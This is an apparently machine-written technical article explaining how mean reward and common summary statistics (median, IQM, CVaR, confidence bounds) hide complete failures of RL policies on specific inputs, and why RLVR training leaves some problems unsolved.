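# Detecting Input-Specific Failures in Reinforcement Learning Policies Hidden by Aggregate Reward

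## Policies, inputs, training seeds and average reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the outcome with a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes in an observation and outputs an action. Today, the policy is nearly always a neural network. Engineers train policies to play games, move robots, drive cars and solve problems in mathematics and programming. They usually judge a policy by its average reward over many test runs. But a policy with a high average can still fail every time on certain inputs. The average doesn't reveal these failures, so engineers need other methods to find those inputs before the policy is put into use.

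### One task, twenty policies

In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained policies to reach a goal on an open eight-by-eight grid. Each attempt, called an episode or rollout, begins with a starting cell and a goal cell. The policy receives the coordinates of both and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. The episode ends when the policy reaches the goal or after 16 steps.

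The policy uses a network to estimate how promising each cell is for the current goal, then moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest estimate. During training it sometimes moves at random instead, because otherwise it could never find a better route. After 500 training episodes, Dash switched off the random moves and tested the policy.

The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Many algorithms discount it, which means they reduce each reward slightly for every step that passes before it arrives. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, use a maze with a discount factor of 0.99 per step and a single reward of 1 at the goal. A policy that reaches the goal in about 16 steps earns a return of roughly 0.85, while one that takes 200 steps earns about 0.13. Without discounting, the return on Dash's grid is either 1 or 0, so the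 average return equals the share of episodes that succeed.

Dash ran the whole procedure 20 times, changing only the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Which choices the seed fixes depends on the set-up. In another grid task, from *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), it fixes the network's initial weights, the order in which the policy visits the training maps, and the random draws behind its actions. Rerunning a seed there reproduced the final weights bit for bit. The seed tends to fix less for language models, because every run can start from the same pretrained network. In *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains language-model agents on machine-learning tasks, the seed changes only the order of the tasks and the sampling of the attempts.

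Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each policy it produces to one animal. Policies from the same algorithm differ partly because they start with different weights and partly because each policy's actions determine what data it learns from next. Dash's 20 policies shared the same grid, network design and learning rule, but their success rates on test episodes ranged from 26% to 67%, with an average of 44%.

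### What counts as an input

An input is whatever stays fixed during an episode but can change between episodes. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call it the context in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and describe it as a seed, an ID or a list of parameters. For a game-playing policy, it is typically the level. Procgen, OpenAI's set of research games, generates every level from a number, and the standard protocol trains a policy on 200 levels and tests it on the full range of levels. For a driving policy, the input would include the destination, location, weather and time of day.

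A language model's input is the prompt, and a robot's input can be the arrangement of objects on a table. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and leave two red ones alone, always from the same ten placements of the three balls. The policies learned by imitating a human operator, without reinforcement learning, but the testing problem is the same.

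The tester partly decides which factors count as input and which count as chance, and this decision affects what a failure looks like. Suppose the input on Dash's grid is only the goal. A policy that reaches a certain goal from 21 of the 63 other cells then has a success rate of one third on that input, so its failures look random even though nothing on this grid is random after training. If the input is the start and goal together, the same policy always succeeds on 21 of the 63 inputs with that goal and always fails on the other 42.

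### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A language model can be trained with rewards from a program if the problems have checkable answers. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The term comes from Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and the model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular (Gupta and Joshi, *Checking the Checkers*, 2026). The model writes several answers to one problem, and the program marks each 1 or 0 by comparing it with an answer key or, for code, by running tests. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. In an example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), marks of 1, 0, 1, 0 become +1, −1, +1, −1. The update makes answers with positive numbers more likely and those with negative numbers less likely. If all the marks are equal,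 every number is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In the terms used for the grid, writing one answer is an episode and its mark is the return.

### The success table

All of this fits into one table with a row for each training seed k and a column for each input x. Each cell contains the probability p(k, x) that the policy from seed k succeeds on input x. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for a language model as the total probability that the model assigns to correct answers to problem x. Here is an invented table for three seeds and four inputs.

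| | Input A | Input B | Input C | Input D | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Seed 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Seed 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Column mean | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | **0.80** |

The usual headline figure is the number in the corner. With K seeds and N inputs it is

mean success = (1 / KN) × the sum of p(k, x) over all k and x.

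Researchers often compute average reward in two steps. They average one policy's results over inputs, which is how Kirk and colleagues define a policy's expected return, and then average over the few policies they have trained. *Let's Play Again* (2019) described training a few candidates and reporting some aggregate of their scores as common practice. Dash's 44% is such an average, taken over all 1,280 combinations of 20 seeds and 64 goals. RLVR also uses an average in training, because its objective is the mean of p over the training problems. When a task is scored in points, as many games are, the tester has to either choose a score that counts as success or fill the cells with average returns.

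A tester can't observe a cell's success rate directly, so they estimate it by running episodes and counting successes. These estimates are coarse. With eight answers per problem, a common number in RLVR, Chen and colleagues note that the observed rate can only be 0/8, 1/8 and so on up to 8/8. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will get eight wrong answers in a row about 43% of the time. Tests on physical robots are coarser still. One of Cowling's policy types, trained on 100 demonstrations, succeeded in 37 of 40 episodes, which covered four seeds and ten placements with one attempt per cell. From one attempt, a tester can't tell whether a failure was a chance slip or a placement that the policy never manages.

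### Three sources of variation

Results in such a table differ because some seeds give better policies than others, some inputs are harder than others, and the same policy can succeed on an input once and fail on it the next time.

The same policy can produce different results on the same input for several reasons. Reveron-Fonseca's policies draw each action at random from a set of learned probabilities. On Cowling's arm, physical variation alone was enough to change the results. When the same trained policy ran twice through the ten placements, the two totals differed by two successes on average. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times with language-model agents. They turned off sampling randomness wherever the model allowed it, but outcomes still varied between runs. They name rounding differences in parallel arithmetic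 and server load among the remaining causes.

Older work did not always separate the effects of the training run, the starting position and chance. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) took a step forward by measuring variation across training runs separately from variation across episodes of one finished policy. But it pooled all the episodes of a policy, so its results could not distinguish a hard starting position from bad luck.

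Reveron-Fonseca's experiment separates the sources of variance in episode outcomes. The agent must find and pick up a red ball on a seven-by-seven grid within 32 steps, seeing only the patch directly ahead. Policies from 30 seeds each played 64 test maps three times, giving 1,920 seed-map pairs. The simpler of the two network types has no memory and succeeded in about 59% of episodes. For this network, differences between seeds account for about 1% of the variance in a single episode's outcome, differences between maps for 37%, and differences between repeated episodes on the same map for 54%. The remaining 8% comes from particular pairings of seed and map, where a policy does better or worse than its own average and the map's average would suggest.

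On this task, the map is therefore a much better predictor of success than the seed that produced the policy. The proportions are specific to one small task and one algorithm, and the third source is absent on Dash's grid. The 8% deserves more attention than its size suggests, because it includes failures specific to one policy on one map. The variance is computed over 1,920 cells, so it stays small even if a few of them hold a zero where their neighbours hold a one.

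### Failing sometimes and failing always

A policy that succeeds nine times out of ten on each of ten inputs has a mean success rate of 90%. So does a policy that always succeeds on nine of those inputs and always fails on the tenth. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy, the usual score for language-model agents, likewise does not distinguish predictable failure on specific tasks from random failure at the same rate.

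The first policy fails occasionally, while the second has a complete failure, meaning an input on which a given policy's probability of success is zero or too small to matter. The difference shows over repeated attempts. If a policy succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues calculate that for p = 1/8 and 256 attempts, this chance is indistinguishable from certainty, whereas for p = 0 it is zero for any k.

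A policy's probability of success on an input can be exactly zero. One of Dash's policies reaches the goal at (3, 4) from every starting cell but reaches the goal at (7, 3) from none, because it never moves into (7, 3) from a neighboring cell. A language model that samples its words rarely has a success probability of exactly zero, so complete failure also includes probabilities "too small to matter", such as one correct answer in a million attempts for someone who asks once.

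A consistency measure alone does not distinguish consistent success from consistent failure. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate, and average over tasks. The score is 1 when an agent always succeeds and also when it always fails. The first policy above would get 0.64 and the second would get 1. That is reasonable for a measure designed to be independent of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also prefer failures that people can anticipate, because a user who knows about the tenth input can send it elsewhere. If nobody knows, the policy will fail every time that input comes up.

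It also matters whether the failing input resembles those used in training. Dash's policies trained on starts and goals from the same 64 cells on which they later failed, so unfamiliar inputs don't explain the failures. Procgen's test levels are mostly new to the policy, but they come from the same generator as the training levels. Kirk and colleagues distinguish both situations from a change in the kind of input, such as moving a robot policy from a simulator into the real world. *MLToolBench* measured one such change. Its best-performing training method reached 68.7% on tasks of the kind used in training and 48.0% on other kinds, and its three seeds stayed within two percentage points of one another on each. Comparing the seeds did not reveal the 20-point drop because it occurred in all three policies.

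### From the algorithm to one policy

The mean over the whole table tells a researcher how good the policies that an algorithm produces tend to be. A developer, however, deploys one policy, which is a single row of the table. In the invented table the algorithm scores 0.80, but a customer who receives the policy from seed 1 and needs input D gets 0.0. Inputs also don't arrive as evenly in use as they appear in a test set. An input that makes up a hundredth of the test may make up a third of the traffic, or may occur once a year in a situation where failure has severe consequences. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave their safety scores out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare but severe failures.

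Before deploying a particular policy, a developer must measure more than its mean reward. On Dash's grid this is easy, because there are only 4,032 combinations of start and goal and a computer can run through every one. But nobody can list all the streets a car will drive down or all the prompts people will type.

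## How an average hides a complete failure

Suppose an engineer trains policies with 20 seeds and tests each policy on the same 50 inputs. The resulting success table has 1,000 cells and a mean of 0.96. At least four very different tables have that mean.

- Case a: every cell is 0.96, so every policy fails now and then on every input.
- Case b: two inputs fail completely for all 20 seeds, and the other 48 always succeed.
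- Case c: each seed fails completely on two inputs of its own, 40 different inputs in all, and succeeds on the rest.
- Case d: one seed fails completely on 40 inputs, and the other 19 seeds always succeed.

Cases b, c and d each contain 40 zeros and 960 ones. Case a contains no complete failure.

The engineer would respond differently to each case. In case a, a user can try again, because two attempts in a row both fail only once in 625 times. In case b, all 20 training runs produced the same two failures, so a twenty-first seed is unlikely to help. In case c, every policy has a defect, but the other 19 policies handle any input that one policy fails on. In case d, the engineer can discard one policy.

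### Averages by seed and by input

| | Seed averages | Input averages | Standard error across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case a | all 0.96 | all 0.96 | 0 |
| Case b | all 0.96 | 48 at 1.00, two at 0 | 0 |
| Case c | all 0.96 | 40 at 0.95, ten at 1.00 | 0 |
| Case d | 19 at 1.00, one at 0.20 | 40 at 0.95, ten at 1.00 | 0.04 |

The seed averages are the same in cases a, b and c, and the input averages are the same in cases c and d, so neither set can replace the full table, and neither can both sets together. In a fifth table, 40 inputs could succeed 95% of the time for every seed while the other ten always succeed. Its seed averages and input averages would match those of case c exactly, but it would contain no complete failure.

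Researchers often print an error bar next to the mean, commonly the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the seed averages divided by the square root of the number of seeds. If the engineer knows each cell exactly, the standard error is zero in cases a, b and c because all 20 seed averages are equal. With one episode per cell, chance would give case a an error bar of about 0.006, while cases b and c would stay at zero because nothing in them is random. Cases b and c would therefore look more dependable than case a, even though their tables are full of complete failures.

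Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn against using such error bars to judge how much policies differ, because the standard error shrinks as researchers add runs, however far apart the policies are. The standard deviation doesn't shrink this way, but it can also mislead. Tanaka and Mahmood ran the widely used algorithm PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed with scores near zero, which fell below the band of one standard deviation around the mean.

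An error bar for a single policy has a related weakness. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat the test inputs as a random sample from a larger population. If a tester runs N episodes on each of M inputs, the variance of the policy's mean success rate is

(between + within / N) / M.

Here "between" is the variance of the true success probability across inputs, and "within" is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single outcome on one input. In case a, "between" is 0 and "within" is 0.0384. In cases b and c, "between" is 0.0384 and "within" is 0. With one episode per input, the standard error is therefore 0.028 in all three cases. With 20 episodes per input, it falls to 0.006 in case a but stays at 0.028 in cases b and c.

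Milletarì and Kundu compare averaging to coarse-graining in physics, which describes a fluid as a continuous field rather than as individual particles. The coarse description shows collective behaviour but loses the detail.

A language-model agent's average success rate can hide failures concentrated in certain types of task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on types of office task in the business software ServiceNow. Instances of each type differ only in records and field values. An agent using the model Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7% of instances. If every instance had the same independent chance of success, the agent would succeed on all ten instances for about 9% of task types. It did so for 40.6%, so its failures were concentrated in the remaining types.

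### The median, the interquartile mean and performance profiles

Much of the current practice in summarising reinforcement learning results comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). The paper examines Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that gives an algorithm only two to three hours of play per game. Each column of its table is a whole game, and each cell is the score of a policy trained on that game alone. The scores are human-normalised, so 0 is the score of random play and 1 is that of an average human.

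Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five algorithms 100 times on all 26 games. They then repeatedly drew small groups of runs from the 100 and recalculated the summary scores to see how much a paper's reported score depends on chance. Published medians based on a few runs were often far too high or too low. The larger experiment also suggested that the published ranking of two of the algorithms was wrong.

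Researchers had been reporting medians because one game with an enormous score can dominate the mean. But a median depends almost entirely on how the scores rank. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median. In the 50-input example, 24 inputs could fail for every seed and the median over inputs would still be 1.0.

They recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) instead, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the cells and averages the rest. If 24 of the 50 inputs failed for every seed, the IQM would drop to 0.54. The IQM is also less noisy than the median, so researchers need fewer training runs to detect an improvement.

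The IQM is worse than the plain mean at revealing rarer failures. In cases b, c and d, the 40 zeros all fall within the 250 lowest cells, which the calculation discards, so the IQM is 1.0. Case a, the only table without a complete failure, gets the lowest score, 0.96. Twelve of the 50 inputs could fail for every seed and the IQM would still be 1.0.

*SUN* (2026), which introduces a novelty-seeking method for reinforcement learning, describes a comparison in which the interquartile mean (IQM) hid failed runs. One version of the method collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. On one of the two measures used, that version ranked second by IQM but fifth by median, because the IQM leaves out the collapsed runs. The IQM is still used on Atari 100k. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports that its algorithm's IQM was 34% higher than a competing algorithm's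 and that it outperformed the competitor on 19 of the 26 games.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting a performance profile. For each threshold τ, the profile gives the share of cells with a score above τ:

F(τ) = (number of cells with a score above τ) / (total number of cells).

For scores that are never negative, the area under this curve is the mean. In case a, the curve stays at 1 until τ reaches 0.96 and then drops to 0. In cases b, c and d, it is flat at 0.96 from τ = 0 to τ = 1. A careful reader can infer from its height at zero that 4% of the cells are complete failures, which can't be inferred from the mean, median or IQM.

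But b, c and d have the same profile. Their tables contain the same 1,000 values in different places, so any other number computed from those values without their labels is also the same for all three. Agarwal and colleagues know that summaries discard information. In *RLiable*, a post about the work, Agarwal and Castro (2021) reproduce a figure of differently shaped data sets with identical statistics. They prefer profiles to full tables of scores because the tables become overwhelming beyond a few tasks.

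In their defense, these tools were designed to compare algorithms, not to approve a single policy. Tanaka and Mahmood describe performance profiles in these terms. *SUN* likewise defends the IQM as a measure of typical performance that isn't driven by either tail. A researcher who wants to know which of two algorithms usually works better has reason to set aside a few outlier runs. But it is a mistake to use the resulting number to decide whether to deploy a particular policy.

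*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) examines MBPO, an algorithm that trains partly on data from a learned model of its environment. MBPO outperformed the algorithm it builds on in one popular set of simulated control tasks. In another set, which uses the same physics engine, it did no better than an untrained policy on seven of 15 tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil argue that an average gain is of little value to someone who can't anticipate which tasks the algorithm will fail on.

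### Averaging only the worst results

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of the worst results, such as the lowest 10%. In the example, the lowest 10% is 100 cells. In cases b, c and d, these are the 40 zeros and 60 ones, so the CVaR is 0.6. In case a it is 0.96. Unlike the IQM, CVaR ranks case a, the only table without complete failures, first.

The result depends on what the tester averages before picking out the worst. Suppose the tester pools individual episodes instead of cells. In all four cases 4% of the episodes fail, including in case a, so the worst 10% always contain four failures for every six successes and the CVaR is 0.6 throughout. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove a general version of this. If the share of runs that fall short of the maximum return is smaller than the chosen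 fraction α, then

CVaR = (mean − (1 − α) × maximum) / α.

With a mean of 0.96, a maximum of 1 and α = 0.1, this gives 0.6, which tells the tester nothing beyond the mean. To distinguish a complete failure from bad luck, the tester has to estimate the success rate for each cell and then look for the worst cells.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, do this for one policy at a time. They generate 10,000 solvable levels, run the policy ten times on each, and select the levels with the lowest success rates. Then they run the policy again on those levels and report only the new results. The second run matters because some levels rank lowest through bad luck. In case a, about 17 of the 50 inputs would produce at least one failure in ten episodes, although all 50 are equally easy. On a simulated robot navigation task, several training methods had similar success rates over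 all levels but differed on their worst ones.

In the example, this procedure gives 0.96 in case a and 0.6 in cases b and c. But Rutherford and colleagues average the result over seeds, which almost hides the bad policy in case d: 19 policies score 1.0 and one scores 0, so the average is 0.95. A CVaR of 0.6 is also ambiguous, since it could come from five inputs that each succeed 60% of the time, with no complete failure.

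### Measures of reliability and reproducibility

Chan and colleagues measure dispersion and risk both across training runs and across one policy's episodes. They use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, for dispersion and CVaR for risk.

One study tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs for each task and 30 episodes for each final policy. The two algorithms with the best median performance, SAC and TD3, did relatively poorly on every reliability measure taken after training. This result supports reporting reliability separately from typical performance, but the reliability measures can still miss complete failures.

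The interquartile range across seeds is zero in all four cases. Even in case d, the bad seed is only one of 20 and lies outside the middle half. Across the episodes of that bad policy, the range is zero too, because it fails on 80% of the inputs and both percentiles are 0. CVaR across seeds does reveal case d, where the worst two seeds average 0.6. It remains 0.96 in cases a, b and c. CVaR across the episodes of one policy is 0.6 in each of those three cases, for the reason that Bourigault and colleagues prove. (Chan and colleagues define CVaR as the average of all values at or below a percentile. When many values tie at that percentile, this can take in the whole table, so the figures here include only enough of the tied values to make up 10%.)

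Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, start from an imaginary robot that cooks breakfast. One policy makes the best breakfast ever on 85% of mornings and burns all the eggs on the other 15%, about one day a week. Another makes a slightly worse breakfast every day. Their average returns are equal, but most people would presumably choose the second robot. Flageat and colleagues therefore propose a lower confidence bound:

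LCB = mean return − α × spread.

The user chooses the weight α according to how much they dislike variation. This α is unrelated to the fraction in CVaR. Flageat and colleagues measure spread with the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the distances between each episode's return and the median return.

The bound can change which algorithm looks best. On a simulated four-legged robot with varying starting positions, SAC had a mean return of 7,269 against 5,306 for evolution strategies, a method that improves a policy by making random changes to its weights. With α set to 2,000, evolution strategies scored higher, with 4,627 against 3,646 for SAC.

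But the median absolute deviation detects burnt breakfasts poorly. Suppose a perfect breakfast scores 1, a burnt one scores 0, and the steady robot always scores 0.85. More than half of the unreliable robot's breakfasts score exactly 1, so its median distance from the median is zero. Both robots therefore get an LCB of 0.85 whatever α the user picks. Flageat and colleagues chose this measure of spread because a few outlying episodes barely affect it, but here the user cares about those episodes. They also report results with the standard deviation. In this example, using the standard deviation with α = 1 gives the unreliable robot an LCB of 0.49 and the steady one 0.85.

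The table below shows these measures for the four cases, with CVaR over the worst 10% and α = 1 in the LCB. In case d, each single-policy measure has one value for the 19 good policies and another for the bad one.

| Measure | Case a | Case b | Case c | Case d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR across seeds (Chan and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| CVaR across one policy's episodes (Chan and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 or 0 |
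| LCB with median absolute deviation (Flageat and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 or 0.20 |
| LCB with standard deviation (Flageat and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 or −0.20 |
| CVaR over inputs, averaged over seeds (Rutherford and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Every measure except the last gives cases a, b and c the same value. The tester can distinguish cases b and c from case a only by calculating the success rate for each input and then finding the lowest. The bad policy in case d is easy to find by testing it on its own, because its plain mean is only 0.20. No measure in the table distinguishes b from c or identifies the failing inputs.

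### Partial credit and scores without a ceiling

So far, a complete failure has scored 0. Many reward functions also give partial credit for progress, which brings the scores of failures closer to those of successes. Suppose the robot in case b scores 0.8 every time on the two failing inputs because it picks up the object and carries it most of the way but never puts it down in the right place. The mean rises from 0.96 to 0.992, and the mean of the worst 10% of cells rises from 0.6 to 0.92, even though the robot still never finishes the task on those inputs.

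Rescaling rewards can also hide a complete failure. In one experiment by Bourigault and colleagues, a language model takes three steps to answer a financial question and review its answer. They scale the rewards so that the total return is (3 + u)/2, where u is the quality of the final answer from 0 to 1. A perfect answer gets a return of 2.0 and a worthless one gets 1.5. This is harmless in an experiment about how accurately a method estimates CVaR, but a reader who saw only the return might think the worthless answer was decent, because it gets 75% of the maximum.

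One protection is to decide what counts as success before averaging. *RoboAware* (2026), a study of robots that combine several skills, scores each episode 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no credit for partial progress. It also distinguishes the average of the tasks' success rates from the average over all episodes. The two agree only if every task has the same weight in both. If a tester ran 20 episodes on each of the 48 good inputs in case b but only five on each failing one, the average over all episodes would be 0.99 instead of 0.96.

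When scores have no upper limit, a very high score on one input can also offset zeros on others. If one input in case b scored 3 instead of 1 for every seed, the mean would be 1.0 despite the two complete failures.

Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a high average can hide poor results on Atari 100k. They split the 26 games into 13 on which earlier agents had done well relative to humans and 13 on which they had done badly. The agent DIAMOND had the best overall mean human-normalised score, 1.46, but the worst result of any agent compared on the harder half. Its mean on the easier half was 21 times its mean on the harder half, and it scored 4.54 on Breakout alone. Lim and colleagues add that when scores range this widely, a performance profile draws attention to the high end and squeezes the failures into a corner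 of the plot.

One proposal is to combine the averages of the benchmark's two halves with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either average is low. For averages of 0.1 and 11, the harmonic mean is about 0.2, while the ordinary mean is 5.55. However, each half's average is still an ordinary mean over 13 games, so a high score on one game can offset a zero on another in the same half.

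## Why training leaves some inputs unsolved while the average rises

As Dash's grid showed, policies can fail completely on familiar inputs too. This is partly because the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its expected reward, which in RLVR is the mean of p over the training problems, regardless of which problems contribute to it. If a policy solves each of 100 problems half the time, an update that raises p to 0.6 on 90 of them and lowers it to zero on the other ten still raises the mean from 0.50 to 0.54. An input that rarely comes up in training has even less effect on the expected reward.

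*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three questions. One model answers them correctly with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and another answers each correctly with probability 0.5. The first model has the higher mean, 0.601 compared with 0.5, but it will almost certainly get the third question wrong.

Mean reward can rise while some inputs remain unsolved, but a policy that solved every input would have a higher mean still, and an ideal optimiser would find it. Real training often doesn't, because of how the algorithm computes its updates.

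### Unsolved inputs give almost no gradient

Consider a policy that chooses between a right and a wrong action on one input. A single number z, called the logit, sets the probability of the right action:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward on this input is p. Its gradient, the amount by which it changes for a small change in z, is

dp/dz = p(1 − p).

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives this expression for a policy with two actions. The gradient is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. A small gradient is harmless near p = 1, where the policy has little left to learn, but near p = 0 it slows learning when the policy still has almost everything to learn.

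The factor p appears because the policy must produce the right action itself to earn a reward for it. In supervised learning, the trainer supplies the right answer, and the usual objective, log p, has the gradient 1 − p, which is largest on the inputs the model gets most wrong.

| p | Gradient with reward, p(1 − p) | Gradient with supplied answers, 1 − p | Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers |
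|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.8% |

If the algorithm follows the reward gradient in small steps, p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². An input that starts at p = 0.001 then takes about 76 times as long to reach 0.5 as one that starts at 0.1.

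*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a similar result for language models. The expected gradient for an input is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small, whether its average reward is high or low. If the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p). The result also holds for PPO. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and each input's share stays just as small.

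*ExTra* (2026) proves that in GRPO, the reward part of the update has zero gradient if all eight answers are wrong. Some versions of GRPO also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from an earlier version of itself. In an all-wrong group, only this penalty remains, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that it can cause a model to drift or even unlearn on hard problems.

The last column of the table shows how often a group contains anything to learn from. At p = 0.3 about 94% of groups do, but at p = 0.001 only 0.8% do. A single right answer among eight has a large effect, with a weight of +2.65 compared with −0.38 for each wrong answer, but a problem with a low p may never produce one. Chen and colleagues trained for 20 passes through their problems, with eight answers per problem in each pass. On that schedule, a problem with p = 0.001 has an 85% chance of never producing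 a right answer if p doesn't change.

*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) calls this the learning cliff. One remedy it describes is to add a prefix, the beginning of a worked solution, to the prompt during training. On hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, this raised the expected reward from 0.091 with no prefix to 0.790 with the longest one. But users won't supply part of the solution, so the model must also learn to solve the problem without it.

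Without such help, the model can improve on an unsolved problem only indirectly. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) explains that the model learns from problems of intermediate difficulty and may get better at the unsolved ones too, because all problems share the same weights.

### An update for one input changes the others

Shared weights can also do harm. When an update that improves the policy on one input makes it worse on another, researchers call this interference. Schaul and colleagues show how it works with two inputs and two actions. The first action is right on input 1 and the second is right on input 2. The policy has one weight for each input, a and b, and one shared weight, c:

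p₁ = σ(a + c) and p₂ = σ(b − c),

where σ is the function that turned z into p above. Raising c makes the first action more likely on both inputs, which helps on input 1 and hurts on input 2.

Write g₁ for p₁(1 − p₁) and g₂ for p₂(1 − p₂). If the algorithm follows the gradient of p₁ + p₂, then

- p₁ changes at the rate 2g₁² − g₁g₂
- p₂ changes at the rate 2g₂² − g₁g₂.

Suppose training starts at p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.3. Then p₁ changes at a rate of about −0.005 and p₂ at about +0.078, so the average rises while the policy gets worse on input 1. This happens whenever g₂ is more than twice g₁. Schaul and colleagues call such regions "winner-take-all" and calculate that a policy that is initially poor on both inputs has a more than 50% chance of starting in one.

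As p₂ approaches 1, g₂ shrinks and input 1 can begin to improve. By then p₁ is so low that it rises extremely slowly, and the learning curve flattens. With eight inputs, Schaul and colleagues saw a series of these plateaus, each taking exponentially longer to leave than the one before.

In this small model the failure is temporary, because training settles only when the policy solves both inputs. But an engineer who sees a flat curve will probably conclude that training has finished. If they stop there, the policy will fail almost every time on input 1.

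Interference disappears when inputs share no features. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that trains in one room, then moves to a second room a third of the way through training. When the two rooms had completely separate features, the agent's performance in the first room stayed high. But separate features also prevent the agent from applying what it learned in one room to the other, and large tasks depend on such transfer.

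In language models, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe the effect of one small update with a formula. If the model trains on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

learning rate × K × A.

Here A is the weight that the algorithm gives to y, positive for a good answer and negative for a bad one. K is the dot product of the gradients of the log-probabilities of y and y′. It is positive when a small gradient step that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely, and negative when it makes the other less likely.

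In one study, researchers trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracked the probability of correct answers that the original model had written. That probability fell during training while average accuracy on four benchmarks rose. After about 300 steps, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when both had 256 attempts at each. A falling probability isn't a failure in itself, since the model may have switched to a different correct solution. But across the checkpoints they compared, larger falls were associated with larger losses of solvable problems.

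*POPE* (2026) reports a more direct test that paired a hard training problem with an easy one. When the two were unrelated, reward on the easy problem rose early while progress on the hard one stalled. A related easy problem helped somewhat, but learning on the hard one was still slow.

In *ReSI-Math* (2026), a model trained on one problem at a time. After retraining on a problem it had solved in 11 of 16 attempts, it solved that problem in 16 of 16, but its score on a family of problems it had mastered fell from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. Its average score on a broader development set fell only from 78.1 to 75.0. Such sharp drops are probably less common in ordinary training because each update mixes many problems.

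Whole subjects can also interfere with each other. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) trained models on chat and mathematics, one after the other, in both orders. Training on the second subject typically reduced performance on the first, and training on the first could also make the second harder to learn.

### Solved problems that the policy loses again

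Once all eight answers to a problem are right, the group has no reward gradient, so the algorithm stops reinforcing that problem. Training on other problems still changes the network, and those changes can make it get the solved problem wrong again.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, measure this loss. They call a problem mastered at a given step if all the answers sampled for it are right. If M₁ is the set of problems mastered at one step and M₂ the set mastered at a later step, then

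retention = (number of problems in both M₁ and M₂) / (number in M₁),

and regression is 1 − retention. They call the movement of problems in and out of the set "correct-set turnover".

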